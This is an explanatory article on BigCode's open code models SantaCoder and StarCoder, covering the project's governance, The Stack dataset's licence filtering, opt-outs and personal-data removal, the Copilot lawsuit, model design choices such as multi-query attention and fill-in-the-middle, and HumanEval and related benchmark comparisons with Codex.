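# StarCoder and SantaCoder: BigCode's open code models of 2022 and 2023

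## What BigCode set out to build

StarCoder and SantaCoder are language models that write computer programs. BigCode released SantaCoder in December 2022 and StarCoder in May 2023. BigCode is a research collaboration led jointly by ServiceNow, a software company, and Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models and datasets. It intended the models as an open counterpart to Codex, the OpenAI models behind the early GitHub Copilot. Anyone could download BigCode's models and look through the code they had learned from, and programmers who objected could have their own work removed from that code.

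### Code models

A code model is a large language model trained mainly on source code. It reads and writes text as tokens, short chunks such as a word, a piece of a word or a bracket. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the program is complete. For example, a programmer might type a function's name and a comment saying that it should test whether a number is prime, and the model would write the body.

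Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, in small steps, to raise the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the training text. The weights are their final values, which can be stored in a set of files. Anyone who has these files and enough hardware can run the model, inspect how it works or train it further. Without the files, people can only send requests to a copy that someone else runs.

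### The field in 2022

In July 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a general GPT language model trained further on public code from GitHub, the largest host of open-source software. A separate production version powered Copilot, the coding assistant that GitHub launched that summer, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021). (The software agent that OpenAI named Codex in May 2025 is a different product.) Copilot spread quickly. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of more than a million professional developers using it, and GitHub's own figure that users relied on it to produce 35% of their code in some languages.

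Outside researchers could pay to use Codex, but OpenAI released neither the weights nor the training data. Other groups released more. Salesforce released the weights of CodeGen, a family of models with up to 16.1 billion parameters. *CodeGen* (2022) describes training first on The Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, then on code in six programming languages, and finally on a large body of Python. Salesforce did not release that Python dataset. Meta released the weights of its InCoder models under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and described its data collection and filtering only in outline. PolyCoder's model and data were both public, but at 2.7 billion parameters the model was much smaller than the Codex model that BigCode wanted to match.

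*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes the secrecy partly to the commercial value of these models and partly to legal uncertainty about distributing the training data. The second reason is awkward because the developers with the most doubtful data had the most reason to keep quiet about it.

Researchers could use the paid service to try prompts and collect outputs, but Li and colleagues point out that it limited research on safety and on the models' inner workings, and gave researchers little chance to contribute improvements. Releasing a model's weights without its training data solves only part of this problem. A researcher who has CodeGen's weights but not the Python files it was trained on cannot easily tell whether the model solved a test problem or had seen the answer in training, and programmers cannot check whether their own repositories were included.

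Public code also raised privacy concerns, because it contains names, email addresses and sometimes passwords. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations that process personal information to tell people what they do with it and to let them have it deleted. Li and colleagues argue that a developer can hardly comply without disclosing what data it collected and giving people a way to search that data. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over similar concerns shortly before StarCoder came out.

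BigCode used the term "open-access" for any model whose weights are public, a loose standard that CodeGen and InCoder both met. BigCode objected to what the developers of those models did not release.

### Licences and the Copilot lawsuit

Most of the public argument about Copilot concerned copyright. Programmers who publish code on GitHub keep their rights to it, and they normally attach a licence that sets out what others may do with it. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows reuse with few conditions, usually including keeping the copyright notice with the code. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derived work to share it on the same terms. Whether training a model on such code requires the author's permission was disputed, and still is. In the United States the answer depends largely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying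 without consent. Li and colleagues cite legal scholars who think that defence is strongest when a model's output does not resemble any copyrighted work in its training data.

In November 2022, while BigCode was training its first models, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI (Law360, *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*). Because their code was already free for others to use under open-source licences, they could not bring some of the direct infringement claims common in other training-data cases, according to the law firm Skadden's commentary *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). They based their case on the licence conditions instead. According to an earlier Skadden commentary (2023), they argued that 11 of the licences GitHub offers its users require any copy or derivative to include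 the owner's name, a copyright notice and the licence text, and that Copilot's output included none of these.

The programmers claimed that this was both a breach of contract and a violation of section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name, from a work. A district judge dismissed the DMCA claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically, but let the licence claims go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers* (2024) reported. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) wrote for the panel that Copilot produces a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing one from an existing copy. Mullin (2026),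 in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling as a refusal to turn a narrow rule into a new kind of copyright liability. He was writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case.

The appeal did not cover the two contract claims that remain in the complaint. Whether Copilot's output breaches an open-source licence, the question closest to what angered the programmers, was therefore still undecided in late 2026.

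The question applies to BigCode too, even though it decided early on to train only on permissively licensed code. That choice avoids copyleft terms, but the programmers suing GitHub objected to missing attribution, and the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses also require attribution. If StarCoder reproduces an MIT-licensed function word for word without the notice, the function's author has much the same complaint. BigCode seems to have understood this, since *The Mission*, its statement of purpose, promises work on ways to credit developers when a model outputs a near-copy of their code.

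### How BigCode began and who ran it

The idea for BigCode came out of a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow's research arm and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. De Vries had in mind something like BigScience, an earlier collaboration of hundreds of researchers that released BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, in July 2022. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes this origin and documents how the project worked. The two companies signed a research agreement, committed staff and computing clusters, then invited others to join.

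De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the steering committee, which set the research strategy and organised the project. Working groups and task forces, which any participant could join, did the technical work. When a group could not agree, its lead decided, and the steering committee broke ties as a last resort. ServiceNow's *BigCode*, the project announcement, also promised participants a chance to see the plans for expensive experiments and object to them before the experiments were run.

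By 4 May 2023 BigCode had 675 participants from 62 countries. The largest group, 222 people, was in the United States. The total includes guest experts who joined the chat channels for particular discussions, and the StarCoder paper has 67 authors. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the two companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees over the project, and that volunteers contributed at least as much. So a fairly small core did most of the work, while a large, well-informed group could follow it and step in.

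BigCode also limited who could join. It asked for a professional research background and time to commit, so an ordinary programmer whose code was in the dataset would not normally have qualified as a member. BigCode offered these programmers a search tool and an opt-out instead. Two companies paid for the computing and chaired the committee. Still, OpenAI, Salesforce and Meta offered outsiders nothing comparable, and BigCode published its decisions in enough detail to make these criticisms possible.

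The project moved fast. Its main dates were:

- 26 September 2022: ServiceNow and Hugging Face announce BigCode.
- 27 October 2022: BigCode releases The Stack, its public dataset of permissively licensed code from GitHub.
- 22 December 2022: BigCode releases SantaCoder.
- 4 May 2023: BigCode releases StarCoderBase and StarCoder.

The Stack came so soon after the announcement because ServiceNow had already spent several months downloading repositories and sorting them by licence.

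SantaCoder is a 1.1-billion-parameter model that BigCode trained on Python, Java and JavaScript to test its methods before a large training run. StarCoderBase, the larger model, has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens in more than 80 programming languages. BigCode then trained StarCoderBase on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder.

### The target: matching Codex

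Before the public announcement, BigCode's organisers had decided to train and release a 12-billion-parameter model that matched Codex. By the time of the announcement, they had increased the planned size to 15 billion parameters and still aimed to match Codex.

In practice, "matching Codex" meant scoring as well as code-cushman-001 on tests that anyone with access to the model could run. This was the Codex model available to BigCode for comparison, and OpenAI offered it only through its paid service. Hughes and colleagues say it is not entirely clear whether it was the model in OpenAI's paper, and they cite only an outside suggestion that it was the one inside Copilot.

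The main test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI had published along with Codex. Each problem gives the model the opening of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and the testers run the result against unit tests, which check that the function returns the right answer for given inputs. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. This is much better than comparing the text with a reference solution, because two correct programs can look nothing alike, and Ben Allal and colleagues note that measures of textual similarity correlate only weakly with correctness. The original Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, while GPT-3, the general model that preceded it, solved none.

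A code model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the estimated share of problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes every test. One could simply generate k programs per problem and look, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The usual method is to generate a larger number n of programs for each problem, count the number c that are correct, and compute

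pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every possible set of k programs from the n, and the numerator counts the sets that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random set of k has no correct program in it, and one minus that is the chance of at least one success. If fewer than k of the programs failed, every set must include a success and the formula gives 1. The score for the benchmark is the average over all problems.

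Suppose a model writes 200 programs for a problem and 40 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 160/200 = 0.20, the share that worked. The chance that ten different programs drawn at random from the 200 all fail is 160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × … × 151/191, or about 0.10, so pass@10 is about 0.90. A programmer who wants a single suggestion cares about pass@1, while pass@10 is relevant only if something, such as a set of tests, can pick out a correct program from the ten.

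According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model's true success rate on a problem is one half, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and a tester generates two programs. Both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one works half the time, and both work a quarter of the time. Computing 1 − (1 − p)^2 gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages to 0.625. The formula above gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages to the true value of 0.75.

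The choice of formula mattered for BigCode's comparison with OpenAI. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the StarCoder team generated 200 programs per problem for open models but only 20 for models behind a paid service. The smaller sample would have lowered the paid models' scores on measures like pass@10 if the team had used the shortcut. With the proper formula, it only makes them noisier.

HumanEval has weaknesses that no formula can fix. A Princeton lecture on Codex listed the main ones: the set is small, most of the problems need fewer than ten lines of code, and solutions to some of them, such as testing for primes, may well be in the training data. Each of the 164 problems is worth about 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points amounts to only a handful of problems. BigCode had planned to rely on HumanEval and APPS, another benchmark of Python problems, but decided along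 the way that the two were not enough and made building a broader set of tests part of the project.

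## The training data: licences, opt-outs and personal data

### From GitHub to The Stack

To build The Stack, ServiceNow's team took the names of 220.9 million repositories from GH Archive, a public log of activity on GitHub, covering January 2015 to March 2022. They tried to download them all but got only 137.4 million, partly because owners had deleted some of the others or made them private. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *The Stack* that the downloaded repositories held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were unique.

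The team then identified each repository's licence. Owners of 26.4 million repositories had declared one through GitHub's website. For the rest, the team ran a program that finds licence files and guesses which licence each one contains. It ended up with no licence for 82% of the repositories. The MIT licence covered 9.6% and Apache 2.0 another 2.7%. An author who publishes code without a licence keeps all rights to it, and BigCode left those repositories out. It also left out copyleft code, because copyleft advocates had objected strongly to training models on it. Across 30 popular languages, these exclusions cut the code from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1. The remaining data included a quarter of the Python but only 3% of the TypeScript.

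A repository counted as permissive only if every licence the program detected in it was permissive. The same file often sits in many repositories, and BigCode kept it in The Stack if at least one of them was permissive. This rule correctly keeps a file that started out under MIT and that a GPL project later borrowed, which MIT allows. It also keeps a GPL-licensed file that a programmer copied into a personal project and put under an MIT licence without the right to do so. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask users to report such files. Keeping a file only if all its repositories were permissive would have excluded the legitimately borrowed files as well. To handle both cases correctly, BigCode would have needed to know which repository had the file first.

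BigCode also mislabelled three of the 18 licences on its original list. The MPL, EPL and LGPL are weak copyleft licences, not permissive ones, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* notes. They let proprietary software include the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version of that code must share the modified part. Kocetkov and colleagues learned of the mistake only after finishing their experiments. They did not rerun the experiments, because the affected files made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, but they removed the files from the next release. For that release they also replaced their list with one from the Blue Oak Council, which classifies software licences, and this raised the number of accepted licences to 193.

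The dataset went through three versions before StarCoder:

| Version | Released | Contents | BigCode model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | October 2022 | 30 languages, 18 licences | Small test models only |
| v1.1 | December 2022 | 358 languages, 193 licences, first opt-outs removed | SantaCoder |
| v1.2 | March 2023 | More opt-outs removed, GitHub discussions and code changes added | StarCoderBase and StarCoder |

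### Removing near-duplicates

Removing identical files still left millions that differed only in a comment or a variable name. Training on them wastes computation on repeated text and makes the model more likely to memorise it.

To find these near-duplicates, BigCode treated each file as the set of words in it and measured how far two sets overlap. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of items they share, divided by the number of different items in both together. Take these two functions:

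```
def area(width, height): return width * height
def area(width, depth): return width * depth
```

Each contains five different words. They share four and have six between them, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. BigCode's threshold was 0.85, so these two would not count as near-duplicates. In a file with 100 different words, the same renaming gives a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, and BigCode would keep only one copy.

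Comparing every pair of files this way would be impractical, because 317 million permissively licensed files make about 50 quadrillion pairs. MinHash avoids this by replacing each file with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives each word a number that looks random but is always the same for that word, and the program records the smallest number in the file. Two files get the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered word across both files appears in each. Every distinct word across the two files is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity, which is four in six for the functions above. BigCode did this with 256 hash functions. If two files agree on 218 of the 256 numbers, their similarity is about 0.85. Locality-sensitive hashing then puts files whose lists partly agree into the same bucket, and the program compares only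 files that share a bucket.

Removing near-duplicates cut the number of permissively licensed files by 38.6% and their volume by 53.7%. The method compared the sets of single words in each file, ignoring their order, so it could wrongly match different programs with similar vocabularies. Ben Allal and colleagues put the false-match rate at around 20%. For SantaCoder, they compared runs of five consecutive words instead. Changing one word can alter up to five runs, so they lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7. The new settings removed another 16% to 20% of files, and BigCode used them again for StarCoder.

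To clean StarCoder's data further, eighteen volunteers checked whether samples from 300 file types contained ordinary code written by people, and BigCode dropped 36 of the types. Other filters removed web pages that were mostly markup and cut JSON, a data format, from 338 gigabytes to under 6. Li and colleagues chose 86 languages and say they left out Swift, Apple's main programming language, by mistake. Adding GitHub discussions, code changes and notebooks brought the training set to 816 gigabytes.

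### What the licence filter cost

To test how these choices affected a model, Kocetkov and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on each of several versions of the Python data, for 236 billion tokens each time, and measured pass@100 on HumanEval. Late in the work they found that some training files contained HumanEval problems, so they removed those files and repeated two of the runs.

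| Python training data | Near-duplicates left in | Near-duplicates removed | HumanEval problems removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences only | 27.2% | 37.0% | 36.0% |
| Any licence or none | 36.7% | 44.0% | 45.5% |

Removing near-duplicates raised the score of the model trained on permissively licensed code by almost ten points, even though it left less than half as much text to train on. The model then matched OpenAI's 300-million-parameter Codex, which scored 36.3%, and Salesforce's similar-sized CodeGen, which scored 35.2%. BigCode had shown, at least for a small model, that it could match existing models without using copyleft or unlicensed code.

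In the cleanest comparison, the permissive model still trails by 9.5 points, or about 16 of the 164 problems. It also scores lower at pass@1, 12.9% against 17.3%, and on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Each score comes from a single training run, so a one-point difference in the table means little, but this gap is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

The most likely reason is the amount of code. The permissive Python data came to 191 gigabytes and the full collection to 738 gigabytes, but removing near-duplicates left only about 80 gigabytes of permissive Python. StarCoder was later trained on 35 billion tokens of Python, which was about two passes over 60 gigabytes. At the same ratio of tokens to gigabytes, the small permissive model must have made roughly ten passes over its data. The model trained on the larger collection had more new code and less repetition.

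### Opting out

A permissive licence shows that a programmer was willing to let others reuse the code, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have agreed to have a language model trained on it, since many programmers chose their licences before such models existed. BigCode therefore let programmers withdraw their code. In November 2022 it launched "Am I in The Stack", a web tool that shows programmers which of their repositories are in the dataset. At first, programmers who wanted to opt out had to fill in a form, accept an invitation to a private repository and open a request there, which BigCode checked by hand. Later, two clicks were enough because the GitHub login already confirmed their identity.

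Few people used the opt-out process. Ben Allal and colleagues received nine requests before SantaCoder's cut-off on 31 October 2022, only four days after The Stack came out. The nine objectors owned 299 repositories. The licence filter had already excluded 161 of these, and BigCode removed the other 138. By the time BigCode prepared StarCoder's data, 44 people had opted out.

That number is weak evidence of what programmers on GitHub thought, because most of them had probably never heard of The Stack. Between January and March 2023, BigCode also sought people's views through interviews and workshops with 50 participants, mostly from North America and Europe. Hughes and colleagues report that most felt neutral or positive about their permissively licensed code being used for training, and that none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But the participants were not representative of GitHub's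 users, because BigCode found them at the Alan Turing Institute, in the open-research community around its handbook *The Turing Way*, and at two public events on open data and data rights.

People who opted out gave BigCode their reasons. Some thought it should have asked permission first, or that using their code without paying was unfair. Others worried about legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to them. Some said their code was too poor to learn from, or that it contained personal data. The demand for an opt-in is the hardest to answer. An opt-in dataset would have been tiny, because it would have included code only from programmers who had heard of the project and bothered to reply. That is a good practical reason for choosing an opt-out, but it doesn't mean that everyone who didn't opt out had consented.

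Opting out also had limited effect. BigCode removed the objector's own repositories, but other people's repositories could still contain copies of the same files, and Hughes and colleagues concede that they had no good way to deal with these. Removal applied only to later releases. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by 3 May 2023. Under the terms of use, they were supposed to switch to the newest version, but BigCode had to rely on them to do so. No one had a reliable way to remove a repository's data from a model already trained on it.

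Only a repository's owner could make an opt-out request, not its other contributors. This restriction was still causing trouble in 2026, when Hugging Face released The Stack v3. A contributor to NixOS, a version of Linux, objected to being in the dataset but had no authority to withdraw the project's repositories, and asked on the project's forum for someone who did. Other contributors disagreed in the thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, and one argued that training on NixOS code would make models better at writing it.

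### Removing personal data

A model can learn to repeat the personal data in public code, so BigCode tried to remove it before training. For SantaCoder, it searched for email and IP addresses with regular expressions, which match patterns in text, and for secret keys, the strings that programs use to log in to online services, with an existing tool, detect-secrets. It left names, usernames and passwords for later. To test these searches, twelve volunteers labelled 400 files. The searches found more than 90% of the email addresses and more than 80% of the IP addresses, but only slightly more than half of the keys.

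For StarCoder, BigCode trained a small language model to detect personal data in code. The project paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries a total of $39,000 to label personal data in 12,000 code files of about 50 lines each, and they marked 22,950 items. BigCode trained the model first on 18,000 files that earlier models had labelled automatically, then on the crowd workers' labels.

They compared the two methods by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are personal data, recall is the share of the personal data that gets flagged, and

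F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

so a method scores well only if it does well on both.

| Type of data | Pattern matching (F1) | Trained detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96.8% | 98.2% |
| IP addresses | 78.7% | 91.9% |
| Secret keys | 6.7% | 70.4% |
| Names | Not covered | 91.6% |
| Passwords | Not covered | 81.6% |
| Usernames | Not covered | 61.5% |

For keys, pattern matching with detect-secrets still found about half, but only 3.6% of what it flagged was really a key, down from almost 80% on SantaCoder's 400 files. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to languages such as Go and C#, where detect-secrets raises many false alarms and which the 400 files barely covered. BigCode had also used detect-secrets to pick those files, which probably raised its score on them. The new test is limited too, because it contained only 118 keys. The new detector is clearly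 better, but the rise in F1 score from 6.7% to 70.4% probably overstates the improvement.

The detector still missed about one key in five. Hughes and colleagues give a single F1 score of 90% for it, which doesn't show this miss rate. BigCode gave up on redacting usernames in code because about half of what the detector flagged as usernames was something else. In GitHub discussions, it replaced participants' usernames with numbers but left in mentions of people who had not taken part.

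BigCode had asked the crowd workers to mark names in licence notices separately, since authors usually put them there on purpose. The detector could not learn the difference, so Li and colleagues merged the categories. It would therefore have blanked out many authors' names in copyright notices too, and a notice that StarCoder reproduced from its training data might well lack the author's name.

### Errors in the licensing

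BigCode described its licence filter as stricter than it was. Hughes and colleagues write in the governance card that the project kept only licences without an attribution clause, because it could not guarantee that a model would credit the programmers whose code it had learned from. The Turing Way repeats this claim in a case study. The claim is wrong, because the list of accepted licences for The Stack v1.1 begins with MIT and Apache 2.0, which both require attribution, and includes one called BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. The governance card also requires The Stack's users to respect attribution clauses.

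BigCode would have had little to train on if it had followed the rule it described. Of the repositories it downloaded, 16.9 million were under MIT or Apache 2.0, which require credit, and 0.67 million were under the Unlicense or CC0, the most common licences that don't.

The Stack itself comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because it distributes files with any notices they contain and records where each file came from. The NixOS contributor thought this was not enough, since many projects keep their notice in a separate file that users would have to match to the code themselves. Others in the forum thread replied that the MIT licence requires the notice only on copies or "substantial portions" of a work, and doubted that a model would often reproduce that much.

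Some of the code should not have been in the dataset. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) examined The Stack v1, the generation of the dataset that both BigCode models were trained on. They downloaded up to 10,000 repositories per language under the GPL or the AGPL, a related copyleft licence, and looked for identical files in The Stack. They found 16.1 million, or 6.1% of its 262.7 million files. However, a match does not show who copied whom, and BigCode deliberately kept MIT-licensed files that GPL projects had copied. GitHub-Code, a dataset that openly includes copyleft code, had a lower match rate of 4.8%, so the match rate is a poor way to judge a licence filter.

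Katzy and colleagues' other test is more useful because it finds files that themselves contain licence terms BigCode meant to exclude. They searched the comment at the top of each file in The Stack and found a GPL or AGPL notice in 2.1 million files, or 0.8%. The share was 4% to 15% in the four datasets without a permissive-only filter, so BigCode's filter did remove most of this code. BigCode could have removed more by running the same text search. Katzy and colleagues also counted 5.1 million files with other wording about ownership or copying, but that figure overstates the problem because one of their search phrases, "following conditions are met", comes from the standard BSD licence, which is permissive.

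In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used World of Code, an archive of the history of nearly all public repositories, to find where each file in The Stack v2 had first appeared. This 2024 successor to The Stack also includes code with no licence, which has drawn a complaint titled *Legal issue(s)* on the dataset's Hugging Face page. They found that 1.9% of its 583 million files had a permissive label although the earliest known copy was in a project with a restrictive licence (1.0 million files) or no licence (10.3 million). Some of these will be false alarms, because a file can have a different licence from the project around it, and the earliest public copy is not always the original.

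BigCode trained StarCoder on v1.2, so these counts do not apply directly to the model. But BigCode labelled the files in v1.2 with the licences of the repositories it found them in, without checking where the files first appeared, so v1.2 very likely contains wrongly relicensed copies too.

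## Model design and benchmark results

### Multi-query attention

BigCode built SantaCoder, and later StarCoder, with multi-query attention, which makes a model more efficient to run for many users at once, and fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches it to insert code into an existing file.

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. A layer does this in many parallel "heads", each of which normally has its own queries, keys and values.

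The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the model writes, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. The stored data grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next token. With many users at once, moving this data can take longer than the arithmetic. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

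StarCoder has 40 layers with 48 heads each, and every key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, ordinary attention would need this much memory per token:

2 × 40 × 48 × 128 × 2 bytes = 983,040 bytes, or 960 KiB

StarCoder stores both a key and a value for each token. Its attention heads share one set of keys and values instead of using 48 separate sets, which reduces the memory needed per token from 960 KiB to 20 KiB. StarCoder accepts up to 8,192 tokens of context, four times as many as SantaCoder. Storing the keys and values for a full context takes 160 MiB, compared with 7.5 GiB for ordinary attention.

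StarCoder's weights take up about 31 GB at 16-bit precision. On a chip with 80 GB of memory, the remaining space would hold the keys and values for six full contexts with ordinary attention, or almost 300 with multi-query attention, ignoring the other memory the software needs.

### Fill-in-the-middle

A model that only ever continues a text is awkward to use in an editor, because programmers spend much of their time changing the middle of a file. Fill-in-the-middle solves this by rearranging the training data. Take this function:

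```
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

Suppose the software cuts it at the line breaks. The first line is the prefix, the second is the middle and the third is the suffix. The software moves the middle to the end:

```
def average(values):
    return total / len(values)
    total = sum(values)
```

It also puts a special marker in front of each piece. Training then works as usual, with the model predicting each token from the ones before it. When the model predicts the line that computes `total`, its input already contains the function's header and last line, so it learns to write code that fits between them. In an editor, the code before the cursor becomes the prefix, the code after it the suffix, and the model writes the middle.

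In the real training data, the cuts fell at random characters, often inside a word. BigCode applied the transformation about half the time and left the rest of the code in its normal order, so that the model would still learn to write from beginning to end.

### SantaCoder's experiments

Ben Allal and colleagues tested these choices by training several versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, each on 118 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript. Each run took 3.1 days on 96 V100 chips. They scored the models on MultiPL-E, which uses simple conversion rules to translate HumanEval and MBPP from Python into other languages. These are the pass@100 scores on the HumanEval problems:

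| Version | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention and fill-in-the-middle | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| Ordinary attention instead | 36% | 37% | 38% |
| No fill-in-the-middle | 37% | 37% | 39% |
| Only repositories with five or more stars | 30% | 30% | 31% |

Multi-query attention lowered scores by 1 to 4 points and fill-in-the-middle training by 2 to 4. On MBPP, the drops were 1 to 3 points and 1 point. The model with ordinary attention was also larger, at 1.3 billion parameters, because separate keys and values need more weights, so its size may explain part of its lead. OpenAI researchers had argued earlier in 2022 that fill-in-the-middle training was free, that is, it did not harm ordinary left-to-right writing. Ben Allal and colleagues called it "cheap" instead. That seems right, although all these comparisons use the same baseline run. If that run did slightly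 worse than usual by chance, both features would look more harmful than they are.

Training only on repositories with at least five GitHub stars made the model worse, as the last row of the table shows, which surprised Ben Allal and colleagues. GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or show that they like it, and other developers of code models had used stars as a sign of quality. The filter removed over 60% of the data, and Ben Allal and colleagues report that it lowered pass@100 by 3 to 6 points across the two benchmarks and three languages. The model also got worse at filling in missing lines, most of all in Java, where the share of lines it reproduced exactly fell from 64% to 54%.

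The model trained on starred files may have done worse partly because it had less data to learn from. Ben Allal and colleagues thought the quality of the data was also to blame, because the model fell behind early in training. A small dataset hurts mainly once the model has to repeat it. If a token covers about as much text as in StarCoder's Python data, the model would have finished its first pass over the starred files roughly a fifth of the way through training. Repetition can't explain a gap that opens before then. The mix of languages doesn't explain it either, since the filter raised Python's share of the data from 28% to 32% and the Python score still fell.

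Starred code may prepare a model less well for HumanEval even if it is no worse as code, since popular repositories may be full of large libraries, while short exercises like HumanEval's sit in personal repositories that nobody stars. The model trained on starred repositories did slightly better than the baseline at describing Python functions, which Ben Allal and colleagues attributed to the extra Python in its training data. They did not test the filter on larger programming tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether starred code is lower in quality or only less suited to HumanEval. For StarCoder, BigCode kept the unpopular repositories and sometimes put a rough star count at the top of a file for the model to use.

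Two other filters did better. Removing near-duplicates more strictly raised HumanEval scores by 1 to 3 points, and dropping files with almost no comments or almost nothing but comments raised them by up to 2. BigCode used both filters for the final SantaCoder and doubled the training to 236 billion tokens. The longer training clearly improved its scores for writing whole functions, but not for filling in single lines.

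| Model | Parameters | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 6.7 billion | 36% | 38% | 47% |
| CodeGen-Multi | 2.7 billion | 42% | 39% | 39% |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 41% | 47% | 49% |

These are again pass@100 scores on HumanEval. SantaCoder trails CodeGen-Multi on Java by a point, which is one or two problems, although Ben Allal and colleagues claim in their abstract that it beats both InCoder and CodeGen-Multi in all three languages. In the body of the paper, they more carefully call its performance "comparable or stronger". SantaCoder also beat InCoder by 9 to 13 points at filling in missing lines, a task CodeGen-Multi cannot do.

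This is a good result for a model with a sixth of InCoder's parameters, but SantaCoder had the advantage of learning only three programming languages, whereas CodeGen-Multi learned six. More specialised models scored higher still on Python, with 57% for the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono and 60% for a 2.5-billion-parameter Codex.

### Training StarCoder

StarCoderBase has the same design as SantaCoder but about 14 times as many parameters, and BigCode trained it on over four times as many tokens, which took roughly 60 times as much computation. The run lasted about 26 days on 512 A100 chips with 80 GB of memory each, a total of 320,256 chip-hours. Li and colleagues estimate that it used 90 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The training was stable apart from a few restarts. Training StarCoderBase on 35 billion more tokens of Python to produce StarCoder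 added only 3.5% to the training time.

BigCode tested StarCoderBase after every 200 billion tokens of training. In several of the languages with the most data, its scores were still rising at one trillion tokens, so longer training would probably have improved the model. Its scores in some rarer languages had stalled, and its score in R fell during the last 200 billion tokens.

### Did StarCoder match Codex?

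It did on Python. The table shows pass@1 scores. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems that require libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, so it is closer to ordinary work than the short puzzles in HumanEval and MBPP.

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval | MBPP | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 18.0% | 35.0% | 5.7% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 16 billion | 29.3% | 35.3% | 11.7% |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 26.2% | 36.8% | Not reported |
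| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 30.4% | 49.0% | 23.8% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 33.6% | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| code-cushman-001 | 12 billion | 33.5% | 45.9% | 18.1% |
| code-davinci-002 | 175 billion | 45.9% | 60.3% | Not reported |

StarCoder's lead over code-cushman-001 on HumanEval is a tenth of a point, less than one problem, so the two are tied. Its leads of 7 points on MBPP and 8 on DS-1000 are much more convincing. DS-1000 also separates models that score similarly on HumanEval. CodeGen-Mono was only a point behind StarCoderBase on HumanEval but scored half as much on DS-1000's data-science problems.

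StarCoder matched code-cushman-001, the Codex model BigCode had set out to match. By then OpenAI had already deprecated that model, though Microsoft still offered it. The best Codex model, OpenAI's larger code-davinci-002, beat StarCoder by 12 points on HumanEval and 8 on MBPP.

Li and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that StarCoderBase "matches or outperforms" code-cushman-001. They tested this on HumanEval in 19 programming languages, again using MultiPL-E. StarCoderBase scores higher in 8 languages and lower in 11. Eight of the 19 gaps, in either direction, are under one percentage point.

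| Language | StarCoderBase | code-cushman-001 |
|---|---|---|
| Julia | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Racket | 11.8% | 7.1% |
| JavaScript | 31.7% | 31.3% |
| C++ | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Python | 30.4% | 30.7% |
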